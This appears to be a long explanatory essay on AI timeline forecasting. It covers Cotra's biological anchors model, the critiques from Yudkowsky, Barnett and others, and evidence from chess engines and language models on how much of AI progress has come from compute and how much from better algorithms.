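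Cotra thought even 10^27 FLOP was suspiciously low. If so little were enough, some company would probably have built such a model already, or at least something very profitable. She therefore ruled out everything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and lowered the probability of everything between that and 10^27. She applied the correction to all six anchors, but it mattered most for the lifetime anchor, where it removed about 30% of the probability and moved the median to 10^28.

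The **genome** anchor assumes a model that uses about as much computation as a human brain when it runs, with a horizon of 1 to 32 years but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and that researchers might find a similar method. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as big as a human's, so on this view the model that learns video games should have cost only two or three million dollars, yet nobody had managed to build one.

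The **evolution** anchor is an estimate of all the computation that nervous systems have performed since they first appeared, about 600 million years or 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, whose nervous system she estimated at 10,000 FLOP/s. If 10^21 such creatures were alive at any moment, they would together perform 10^25 FLOP every second, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period.

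In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked this figure by converting the solar energy that reached the Earth into computation at the efficiency of a human body, which gave an upper limit of 2 × 10^40 FLOP. The two figures differ by a factor of five, which is close for estimates this crude. Neither figure settles the harder question, raised by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, of how much computation it would take to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt worked on it but made little progress.

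Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that the amount of compute evolution used, or less, would be enough even with 2020 methods. She pointed out that training AlphaStar took less compute than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar was far more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. She also thought engineers could avoid much of the waste in natural selection, such as needlessly large populations.

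Jennifer Lin, who reviewed the report for a criticism contest in 2022, questioned whether compute was enough. She argued that a search succeeds only if the designs being searched include one that works and the search can find it efficiently, and that nobody knows how to specify such a set of designs. She also gave reasons why the architectures of 2022 might not scale to AGI. If Lin is right, the evolution anchor doesn't give an upper limit. That is a serious problem for anyone who, like Karnofsky, uses the anchors mainly to bound the date.

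### From FLOP to a year

To combine the anchors, Cotra multiplied each one's probability distribution by its weight and added the results. The running total in the table is a crude version of this, with each anchor as a single number. It passes 50% at the medium-horizon anchor, so the year in which 3 × 10^34 FLOP becomes affordable should be close to the median forecast. (The researcher David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.)

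Finding that year takes three more projections:

- **Price.** In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, and Cotra assumed that this would double every 2.5 years. That was a compromise between the slow progress of 2008 to 2018, when doubling took three to four years, and the faster pace of earlier decades.
- **Spending.** She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040. The largest technology companies already held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and could borrow more. Eventually spending would level off at 1% of the largest economy's yearly output, a ceiling she based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.
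- **Algorithmic progress.** The compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months. Researchers can't optimise directly for a transformative model, because nobody has one to measure, so Cotra assumed a slower halving time of roughly two to three years, depending on the anchor.

The table below applies these numbers to the medium-horizon anchor, assuming that requirements halve every three years and that the largest budget reaches $300 billion in 2050, well below the ceiling.

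| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $4.6 billion | 7 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^33 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $100 billion | 2.6 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^32 |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10^20 | $300 billion | 1.2 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^31 |

In 2025 the requirement is more than 20 million times the compute anybody can afford. Effective compute then grows about 2.3-fold a year until 2040 and about 1.9-fold a year after that, as spending growth slows, and reaches the requirement around 2048. If requirements halve every two years instead, it gets there around 2043. The short-horizon anchor, with a three-year halving time, gives about 2036.

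Cotra's full model also limits how far each trend can go. Computing can become at most about two million times cheaper by 2100, and better methods can reduce the computation required by at most one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. These limits hardly matter for the short-horizon anchor, but they delay the anchors that require the most computation. They help explain why the model places more than a fifth of its probability after 2100.

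### What the probabilities mean

Hadshar reports that, with Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gives an 8% chance that enough compute will be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* summarises the same curve as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Strictly speaking, these are probabilities that somebody will be able to afford the final training run of one large model by a route like those above. TAI could come later if developers lacked suitable data or training environments, if the models proved unreliable, or if regulation or a catastrophe stopped research. It could come earlier if somebody found a cheaper route, or if a model that was superhuman at some things and poor at others were transformative. Cotra guessed that these possibilities roughly cancelled out and rounded her median to 2050. She considered medians from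 2040 to 2080 plausible.

She spent most of her effort on the anchors and much less on the three projections. She called the hardware price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates, because she had not interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's own forecasts. She spent even less time on algorithmic progress than on the other main inputs.

Hadshar reran the model with forecasts from a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting events, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090 with the anchors unchanged. The superforecasters' answers implied that the compute a dollar buys would double every 4.1 years and spending on the largest training run every 8.4 years, compared with 2.5 years for each in Cotra's version. The median moved later although they expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did. Slower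 growth in spending accounted for the largest part of the shift.

Matthew Barnett raised a more basic doubt in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. He noted that the combined distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Cotra had also entered single numbers for prices, spending and algorithmic progress, so the final curve left out her uncertainty about them. The report barely changed Barnett's earlier view that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away.

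Barnett's arithmetic is hard to dispute. At 2.3-fold growth a year, each order of magnitude takes nearly three years, so 20 of them take more than half a century. He still thought the report usefully rebutted people who expected AI to take centuries, and he praised it for letting readers put in their own numbers.

Barnett also argued that Cotra's hardware forecast was probably too optimistic and that correcting it would push the date back, but AI chips have since improved faster than she assumed. One reader replied that extra uncertainty spreads probability toward both earlier and later dates, so it should also raise the chance of AGI by 2030. Barnett's criticism of the single numbers therefore supports a wider forecast more than a later one.

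### Cotra's revision to 2040

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given a 15% chance by 2036. She wrote that the 2020 figures had been close to her overall view at the time.

Her three main reasons were that she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, she now thought it more likely that short-horizon training would be enough, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast. Her change of mind about horizons alone could explain much of the shift, since the short-horizon anchor becomes affordable about twelve years before the medium one in the calculation above.

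Cotra also corrected her starting price for compute. She had used the V100, an outgoing chip whose successor delivered two to three times as much compute per dollar. Large companies paid one-third to one-half of the rental price she had assumed, and developers had learned to use more of their chips' capacity. Together these corrections raised her 2025 figure roughly tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which brings the date forward by nearly three years at the model's growth rate.

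Cotra also mentioned some reasons to expect later dates: possible regulation, the huge investments that further progress would require, and the difficulty of turning AI's abilities into economic effects. After technology shares fell sharply, she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was somewhat less likely. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten guessed that her timelines had shortened further since 2022, but did not give a newer date from Cotra.

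## Why did Yudkowsky call it a trick that never works?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argued that even a careful estimate of the brain's computing power is almost no guide to when AGI will arrive. He wrote the piece as a dialogue in which a character with his own name argues with Moravec in 1988, an unnamed person on the internet in 2006, and Open Philanthropy in 2020. He also wrote the other characters' lines, so the strength of their replies depended on him. The real replies came from Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, and from readers in the comments.

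Yudkowsky's subtitle, "The Trick That Never Works", claims that forecasts based on computing power have always failed. Paul Christiano objected in the comments that this record means little unless some other forecasting method has a better record. The essay's opening example is also weak, because Moravec did not promise AI by 2010 in his book. But most of Yudkowsky's arguments are about the reasoning behind these forecasts and don't depend on what Moravec wrote.

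### Two graphs nobody can draw

Yudkowsky thought the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Available compute rises, the requirement falls as knowledge grows, and AGI becomes possible when the two meet. He was confident that they would meet eventually, but only the trend in available compute comes from data. Nobody can plot the growth of knowledge, or say how much a given amount of knowledge reduces the requirement.

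Yudkowsky illustrated this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing today's minimum.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the unknown lines matter. Suppose AGI needs ten billion times more compute than anybody can afford, and affordable compute grows tenfold every four years. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold every ten years, the lines meet in about 29 years. If they cut it tenfold every two years, the lines meet in about 13. If methods improve at the slower rate, but in year five somebody finds one that needs a million times less compute, the lines meet in about 11 years, and no graph drawn before year five would have shown that drop.

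Cotra's model does account for growing knowledge, through its estimate of algorithmic progress. Yudkowsky replied that a number this hard to measure could be adjusted to give any date, and joked that it had produced the thirty-year wait that AI forecasters always seem to choose. He also thought the estimate misdescribed progress, because researchers in 2007 couldn't have matched later systems just by spending more on computing. That year, the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 separate models because nobody knew how to get much better results by training one larger model. Yudkowsky challenged Open Philanthropy to say whether old methods with extra compute could match GPT-2 or play professional-level Go.

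Mark Xu, a commenter, suggested that every method has a range in which extra compute improves it, and that new methods mainly extend the range. On this view, performance can still rise smoothly with compute if researchers keep finding new methods at a steady pace. Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, answered that once an old method has stopped improving, no affordable amount of compute will make it match a new one, so it makes little sense to ask how much compute the new method saves. She also saw no reason for the relation between compute and performance to stay the same across methods.

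Kosoy is right that the exchange rate between knowledge and compute can break down. Cotra priced AGI in terms of 2020 methods, and if those methods could never produce it, the price is infinite. But Xu's picture could still be true of AI as a whole, and it is a claim that people can check. (Another commenter, Carl Shulman, argued that compute deserved most of a forecaster's attention because it had grown far more than research labour.)

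### The brain's 20 watts

Yudkowsky argued that forecasting AGI for the year when computers match the brain's computation is the same mistake as forecasting it for the year when they match the brain's power consumption. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the room-sized computers of the 1940s already used thousands of times as much. Comparing wattage is useless because neurons spend energy pumping ions across membranes, while chips spend it switching currents. Brains and AGI will also use computation in very different ways. He thought comparing their computation looks more reasonable only because we know so little about how either uses it.

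Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power seriously if the world were different in certain ways:

- Researchers could measure the power that went into useful computation and leave out the waste.
- AI got systematically better as it used more of this power.
- AI's power use was only now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.
- AI was only now succeeding at tasks like vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which programmers can't spell out as rules.
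- AI seemed to have reached insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect.
- No better measure with these properties was available.

He thought compute was a measure of this kind, but power clearly isn't, if only because computers were already using more than 20 watts some eighty years ago. The comparison with insects is the most doubtful. Yudkowsky's character tells Moravec that if having as much hardware as evolution were enough, supercomputers should already be better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

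The most important condition is that AI improves as it uses more compute. Anyone can test this on machines without knowing anything about brains, and if it holds, compute is worth tracking, unlike watts. But it doesn't establish how much compute human-level ability requires. Forecasters still take that number from the brain, and it could be wrong by a factor of thousands even if everything on Karnofsky's list were true. The 20-watt analogy is therefore a good argument against predicting human-level AI by matching the brain's total compute, but a poor argument against tracking compute at all.

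### A latest date or a best guess?

Yudkowsky described knowledge as a ratchet that usually turns only one way. Methods improve, so anyone who calculates how much computation AGI would need with today's methods will probably get a figure that is too high. His example was an estimate from about 2006 that evolution had used some 10^43 operations to produce the human brain. He said he had dismissed it at the time as absurdly large. He expected researchers to find a method that needed less computation than rerunning evolution, though he hadn't foreseen that they would use gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly making small corrections to its parameters. Rerunning evolution appealed to people mainly because it required no idea of how to design a mind.

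He expected the same of Cotra's central case, in which developers run ten trillion rounds of training on a model with 300 trillion parameters. He thought developers would find another route first, because they want the cheapest and earliest one.

For people who insisted on using biology, Yudkowsky suggested a scale running from the compute evolution used down to the compute one brain uses. In 1960, somebody with an unlimited computer might have had no quicker way to AGI than evolving programs, which would take 10^43 operations. Gradient descent had since cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries would bring it closer to that of a single brain. Yudkowsky called this "nothing but a clever argument", meant to help people who were making a mistake make a smaller one.

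Karnofsky agreed with much of this and said Cotra did too in her report. He had already written in his essay on bounding that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI the way the calculation assumes. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy and attract money and data, until some combination of them could automate enough research. He contrasted the report with climate models, which are meant to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's model leaves out things that are almost certain to matter, so he didn't think it could pinpoint a year.

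What he thought it could do was set limits. Cotra's report argues that by the time one route to transformative AI becomes affordable, "it is plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route". If so, it doesn't matter that developers will choose a different route, because they will choose one that gets them there sooner. Karnofsky drew these limits, largely from her analysis:

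| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

The argument about cheaper routes is a reason to think AI will arrive by 2060 or 2100, but it doesn't support the table's 50% cap on the chance for 2036. Karnofsky had other grounds for the cap, such as the time needed to assemble training data and environments. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that his case against early dates rested mostly on the lack of strong arguments for them and on the burden of proof on anyone predicting something so dramatic.

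Cotra also treated her result as an estimate, not only as a limit. She thought delays might offset the chance of a route that needed less computing power, and offered her probabilities as "a rough central estimate". Readers who took 2050 as her best guess understood her correctly. Karnofsky's distinction defends the report well against people who expected AI to take centuries, but it doesn't defend the median of 2050.

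Yudkowsky also rejected the limit itself, because it assumes that a large enough training run would work. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, and called the opposite assumption "not only tentative but probably false". If he was right, it doesn't matter when developers can afford the training run. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design, with decades of further innovation, would probably work. Astral Codex Ten judged in February 2026 that AI development had not broken with the existing approach and that performance had mostly kept rising predictably with scale, which so far favours Karnofsky's view.

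### Does it matter how efficient the brain is?

Yudkowsky was sure that engineers could in principle build a human-level mind that uses less compute than a brain. One reason was that neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so when the brain recognises something in a fraction of a second, it can't be taking more than about 100 steps in sequence. It compensates with billions of cells working at once. One fast processor can do the work of many slow ones by taking their jobs in turn, but many slow processors can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. Some tasks that take the brain a huge number of operations may therefore take far fewer on a chip.

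His other reason came from physics, and it started a long dispute. He claimed that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. This limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, roughly 0.02 electronvolts at body temperature.

Jacob Cannell, who replied in the comments and set out his own analysis in *Brain Efficiency*, objected that this minimum applies only to a switch that is wrong half the time or takes forever to flip. Fast, reliable switches need more energy. A synapse also does something closer to multiplying two signals than to flipping a bit, and Cannell estimated that multiplying with 8-bit precision takes about 10^5 electronvolts. If 10^14 synapses each handle one signal a second on 10 watts, the brain spends about 6 × 10^5 electronvolts per signal. That energy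 also has to cover wiring, learning and upkeep, so on these figures the brain wastes little of it.

Yudkowsky answered that the brain can be efficient at pumping thousands of ions through a membrane and still be a very inefficient computer, because one or two photons in an optical fibre could carry the same signal. Cannell replied that photons need channels far wider than the smallest synapses, so they suit only long connections. A later response to Cannell, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, reached the same conclusion as Yudkowsky.

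This dispute hardly matters for forecasting AI, because energy per operation differs from the number of operations a task requires, as the commenter Adele Lopez pointed out. A pocket calculator may use more energy on each switch than a neuron uses on each signal, but it multiplies two four-digit numbers in far fewer steps than a person does. The brain could be close to the physical limit on energy per operation and still use more operations than necessary. Cannell fairly responded that Yudkowsky himself had cited energy as evidence of general inefficiency. Yudkowsky's argument from speed is better evidence because it concerns the number of operations.

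Cotra had assumed, contrary to Yudkowsky, that a transformative model would need ten times as much compute to run as the brain. If it needs only a tenth as much as the brain, it takes 100 times less compute to run than she assumed. In her formula, such a model also has 100 times fewer parameters and learns from fewer examples, so training takes about 4,000 times less compute. With effective compute growing 2.3-fold a year, that makes the forecast date about ten years earlier. Karnofsky took Yudkowsky to expect software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain's, and wouldn't bet on that for AGI developed in the coming decades.

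### Averages, contradictions and doubt

Cotra combined several anchors because she didn't trust any one of them. Yudkowsky thought this made things worse. He imagined somebody with five ways to guess the IQ of the cleverest people alive and three ways to guess the IQ needed to destroy the world. Combining the guesses would produce a respectable-looking probability distribution that was still nonsense. He also expected a long report full of alternative calculations to make readers trust the result more, when he thought its author should have discarded the result as too uncertain.

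Averaging works well when several estimates measure the same thing and their errors are independent. If five thermometers are all in the sun, their average is no better than any one of them. Cotra was instead weighting rival hypotheses, which is a reasonable way to express uncertainty if one of them is roughly right. But she gave less weight to the lowest compute requirements, which left little probability that AI could be built with very little compute.

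Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the brain-sized model with a medium horizon barely changes the dates. This answers critics who thought the strangest anchors, such as the one based on nematodes, had distorted the median. But it also means the median depended almost entirely on one anchor, so averaging did little to protect it from a mistake in that anchor.

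Yudkowsky's objections aren't fully consistent, and a character he wrote to represent Open Philanthropy points this out. If training a brain-sized model by brute force would work, Cotra's forecast is a soft upper limit, and methods that need less compute will probably make the true date earlier. If it might not work, AGI could need even more compute than she allowed, and nobody can tell whether 2050 is too early or too late. Yudkowsky therefore couldn't claim both that the estimate was uninformative and that it was predictably late. He conceded "some justice" in this and separated the two claims. He held that the biological estimate provided very little information about the date, and that his own view of AI, which he declined to turn into a year, gave him reason to think 2050 was too late.

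This concession affects how much credit Yudkowsky deserves. Current AI progress supports his view that 2050 was too late, but that view didn't follow from his criticism of the method. Astral Codex Ten reconstructs a better argument for it, which is that deep learning would either succeed quickly or be slow enough that researchers had time to find something better. Either way, AGI would arrive before the 2050s. The argument still assumes that researchers wouldn't be stuck for decades, which Yudkowsky found plausible but couldn't quantify.

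He also rejected the idea that people who doubt their own forecasts should automatically move them later. His character Humbali argues that Yudkowsky's probabilities are concentrated in fewer years than Open Philanthropy's, so if he might be wrong, he should spread them out, which would move the median later. Yudkowsky replied that a forecast with its median 50,000 years away is even more spread out, but it implies about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which few people would call humble.

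Yudkowsky was right about this, because a probability distribution should already include the forecaster's doubts, and somebody who finds an error in it should go back to what they believed before the error, which could be an earlier date. He added that Open Philanthropy had not argued like Humbali, but Karnofsky did do a milder version of this. He wrote that he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which for most topics would mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because of the burden of proof.

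### What changing the anchor would fix

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who took part in the comments, liked Cotra's model but entered his own probabilities for how much compute AGI would need with 2020 methods, instead of relying on her anchors. The anchors informed his probabilities, but he also considered what developers could build with vastly more compute, and thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough. He also thought that methods normally improve more slowly than Cotra assumed but that occasional breakthroughs more than make up for it, and he suggested adding both to the model.

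A forecast like Kokotajlo's avoids most of the problems with using biology. It doesn't assume that AGI will use as much compute as a brain, so the 20-watt analogy and the dispute about the brain's efficiency are weak objections to it. It also doesn't have to average doubtful anchors. Better methods are still a problem, though a smaller one, because the forecaster has to guess how often breakthroughs happen and how much compute they save.

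Adam Shimi, who defended Yudkowsky's position in the same discussion, replied that Kokotajlo still needed to know how much compute AGI takes, and that nobody had good evidence about it. Shimi argued that anyone who knew how to turn compute into AGI would know how to build it, so AGI would already be very close. Yudkowsky likewise doubted that people would get more than about two years' warning. He noted that people had foreseen aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, but had not foreseen that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945.

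This objection applies to every forecast based on compute, but Shimi overstated it. A forecaster can measure how performance improves with compute, and how far it still is from human performance, without knowing how to build AGI. Extrapolating from those measurements is reasonable if the relation between compute and performance holds when methods change. In 2007, when the best film-rating predictor was a patchwork of 107 models, there was no such relation. Whether there was one by 2020 depends on how much of AI's progress had come from compute, and how regularly performance had improved with it.

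## Has compute been the main driver of AI progress?

Compute has been the main driver of AI progress in the sense that it has grown more than any other input, and between 2014 and 2023 it grew much faster than methods improved. But old methods could not have used the new computers well, and many new methods would have achieved little on old computers. Since about 2023 compute and methods may have contributed equally, though estimates differ too widely to tell which has contributed more.

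### Shulman's case for compute

Carl Shulman wanted forecasters to model compute, research labour and elapsed time together, but to give compute "pride of place" because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few. Compute also helps indirectly by letting researchers run more experiments and adopt methods that slower machines can't handle.

Shulman thought hardware was informative about dates in several ways:

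- AGI probably doesn't need vastly more compute than evolution used, which excludes the highest estimates, such as Robin Hanson's.
- AGI is less likely to need less compute than an insect's brain than to need an amount nearer the middle of the range.
- Spending on compute was rising so fast that the next decade or so would cover much of the distance to amounts that ought to be more than enough. That decade therefore deserves a large share of the probability.
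- Someone who thinks each remaining order of magnitude is equally likely to be the one that suffices should expect AGI this century, and probably in the earlier part.
- If Moore's law and similar trends end, the yearly chance of AGI falls.

Without any theory of how minds work, we can assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the 18 orders of magnitude between GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP and Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41. If effective compute grows 2.3-fold a year, as in her calculation, a decade covers 3.6 of those orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of AGI. At tenfold a year, a decade covers ten, and the chance is 56%.

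Vanessa Kosoy objected to the comparison with labour, arguing that a fixed number of researchers keeps finding better methods, so slow growth in labour doesn't imply slow growth in knowledge. Shulman agreed that if compute and labour had always risen together, nobody could tell which mattered more. He relied instead on experiments with old software and new machines, and on shocks such as the arrival of general-purpose graphics chips. He thought this evidence showed that hardware had contributed more to progress, particularly if software written to exploit new hardware counts as a result of the hardware.

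Labour growth has also been catching up with compute growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Shulman's premise fits the previous decades much better than it fits these companies.

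### Credit depends on the order of counting

Kosoy argued that compute can't rescue an old method. As examples, Kosoy asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the search technique in classic chess programs, could match AlphaGo, and whether chatbots like ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, could compete with GPT-3 however large they were. Mark Xu accepted that new methods had "unlocked" the extra compute. But he proposed crediting them only with using compute more efficiently within the range where the old methods still improve. He would count any gains from using more compute as hardware progress.

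A small example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose an old method gains one point for every tenfold increase in compute and a new method gains two. Both score zero on the old computer. On a new computer that is a thousand times faster, the old method scores three and the new method scores six. If the computer is upgraded first, it gets credit for three points and the new method gets credit for the other three. If the method is upgraded first, the score stays at zero until the computer is upgraded, so the computer gets credit for all six.

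Xu's rule is close to the second way of counting. Kosoy was thinking of an old method that has already reached its ceiling. It scores zero on the new computer too, so if the computer is upgraded first, the new method gets credit for all six points. Averaging over both orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives compute 75% of the credit in the first case and 50% in Kosoy's. Several of the studies below report such averages, which don't show how much of the gain required both changes.

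Xu's view also depends on researchers quickly finding the best method for whatever compute they have. Kosoy pointed out that this fits badly with Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, because computers had passed that estimate years earlier without AGI following.

### What chess programs show

Chess is a good test because old programs still run and their games show how strong they are. Paul Christiano asked for an experiment with old and new programs, and Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, supplied the data. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a leading program from about twenty years later.

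Modern software would have let a team win in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, and modern hardware would have cut the cost of the winner's compute by far more than a factor of 1,000. Software therefore contributed 1.7 orders of magnitude and hardware more than three.

Christiano then asked what it would take to reach the strength of 2015 instead. Software looks far more important on that question, because the old program can't reach that strength with any practical amount of compute. In Hippke's tests, doubling a very slow program's compute adds about 300 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength, but after about ten doublings the next one adds only about 30. So an old program has usually used up the large gains from extra compute before it catches up with a new one.

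The answer therefore depends on whether the target is the old level of play or the new one. The old level suits someone who wants to know how much compute a better method would have saved a team in the past. Forecasters usually want to know how AI will reach a level that nobody has reached yet, so the new level is more relevant to them. The answer for the new level is also harder to express in orders of magnitude, because the old method may need effectively infinite compute to get there.

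Hippke ran into a similar problem in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. He first matched an old program, Rebel 6, against a modern Stockfish, which won all 1,000 games, so he couldn't measure the gap. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play equally well, but processors costing under $1,000 had become only about eight times faster. Giving the older version eight times the compute closed between 30% and 50% of the gap in Elo points, depending on the rating list, so software contributed at least as much as hardware over those eight years. Hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less, though he expected the result to hold for longer ones.

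The most striking evidence for software is Hippke's finding, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, that a modern version of the chess program Stockfish on a 1994 home computer would play as well as Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. McCarthy's view that existing machines were fast enough and only ideas were missing was right about chess. But Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks adapt less well to slow hardware, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

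Gains in other kinds of software have also been comparable to gains in hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Grace's 2013 finding that algorithmic gains in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving were 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which logic-solving programs from 2019 running on a 1999 computer solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on a 2019 computer.

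### How fast have AI methods improved?

Ho and colleagues also made the standard estimate for language models. They collected data on the size, training data and text-prediction accuracy of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and fitted a formula to it. The formula has errors fall as models and datasets grow, and treats better methods as equivalent to a steady yearly increase in both. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

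At roughly that rate, better algorithms would have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. That figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues never observed a reduction that large between any two models in their data. Over the same period, the compute used to train models grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for the gain in performance, and attributed 60% to 95% of it to larger models and datasets and 5% to 40% to algorithms.

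Later estimates of progress in methods are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Epoch AI, 2025) combined many tests into one capability score, to compare models too far apart in ability for any single test. It then measured how much the score rises with compute when methods stay the same, and attributed the remaining improvement to methods. This gave a sixfold gain a year. But only three families of Meta's Llama models had suitable data, and their results ranged from fourfold to 20-fold.

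*The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches about threefold a year by a different method, dividing the fall in the price of using open models by the fall in hardware prices. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score, and estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed these estimates and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. It also reported a serious criticism of the 2024 study, which assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any moment. According to the researcher Parker Whitfill, correcting this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

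Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The table shows how much of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, would come from compute itself at that pace.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from better methods | Share of growth due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 61% |
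| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 59% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 47% |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 41% |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 28% to 37% |

Compute has contributed more to progress than methods have only if methods improve less than fivefold a year. Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year is too wide to show whether they do. All these figures are well above the rate of improvement in methods that Cotra assumed in 2020.

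People disagree partly because they measure different things. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, distinguished models that set records from models that match earlier results with less compute. They related 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to training compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025.

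At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. The compute used for the top models had grown about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Methods mattered far more below the frontier than at it. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold, and a single company could train two models that differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 40.

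This helps explain MIRI's high figure, which describes how quickly developers can reproduce an existing ability. A forecaster predicting when the first AGI will arrive cares more about the frontier, where compute explained more of the progress. But Mertens and colleagues treat GPT-4.5 as the top model of early 2025, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ranks it below OpenAI's earlier o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Their result may therefore describe the previous way of building models better than the current one.

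### Gains that grow with scale

All the yearly rates above assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If it saves more at larger scales, then some of the progress attributed to new methods is really due to growth in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with old and new methods.

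Researchers started with a small transformer and removed or replaced one modern component at a time. Most components saved less than half the compute, and some made hardly any difference. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from the transformer itself, suggested a 21.7-fold gain over the LSTM, the standard design for language before 2017. When the researchers tested everything together, the gain was only 7.9-fold. Combining published improvements that were measured separately can therefore greatly exaggerate progress.

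They then trained each design at several sizes. A modern transformer and one without most of the later refinements improved with compute at almost the same rate, so those refinements saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested. The LSTM improved more slowly. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, but 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

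Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. It has three main parts:

- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling after a DeepMind model of 2022, contributed 3.7.
- Everything else they counted contributed 2.6.

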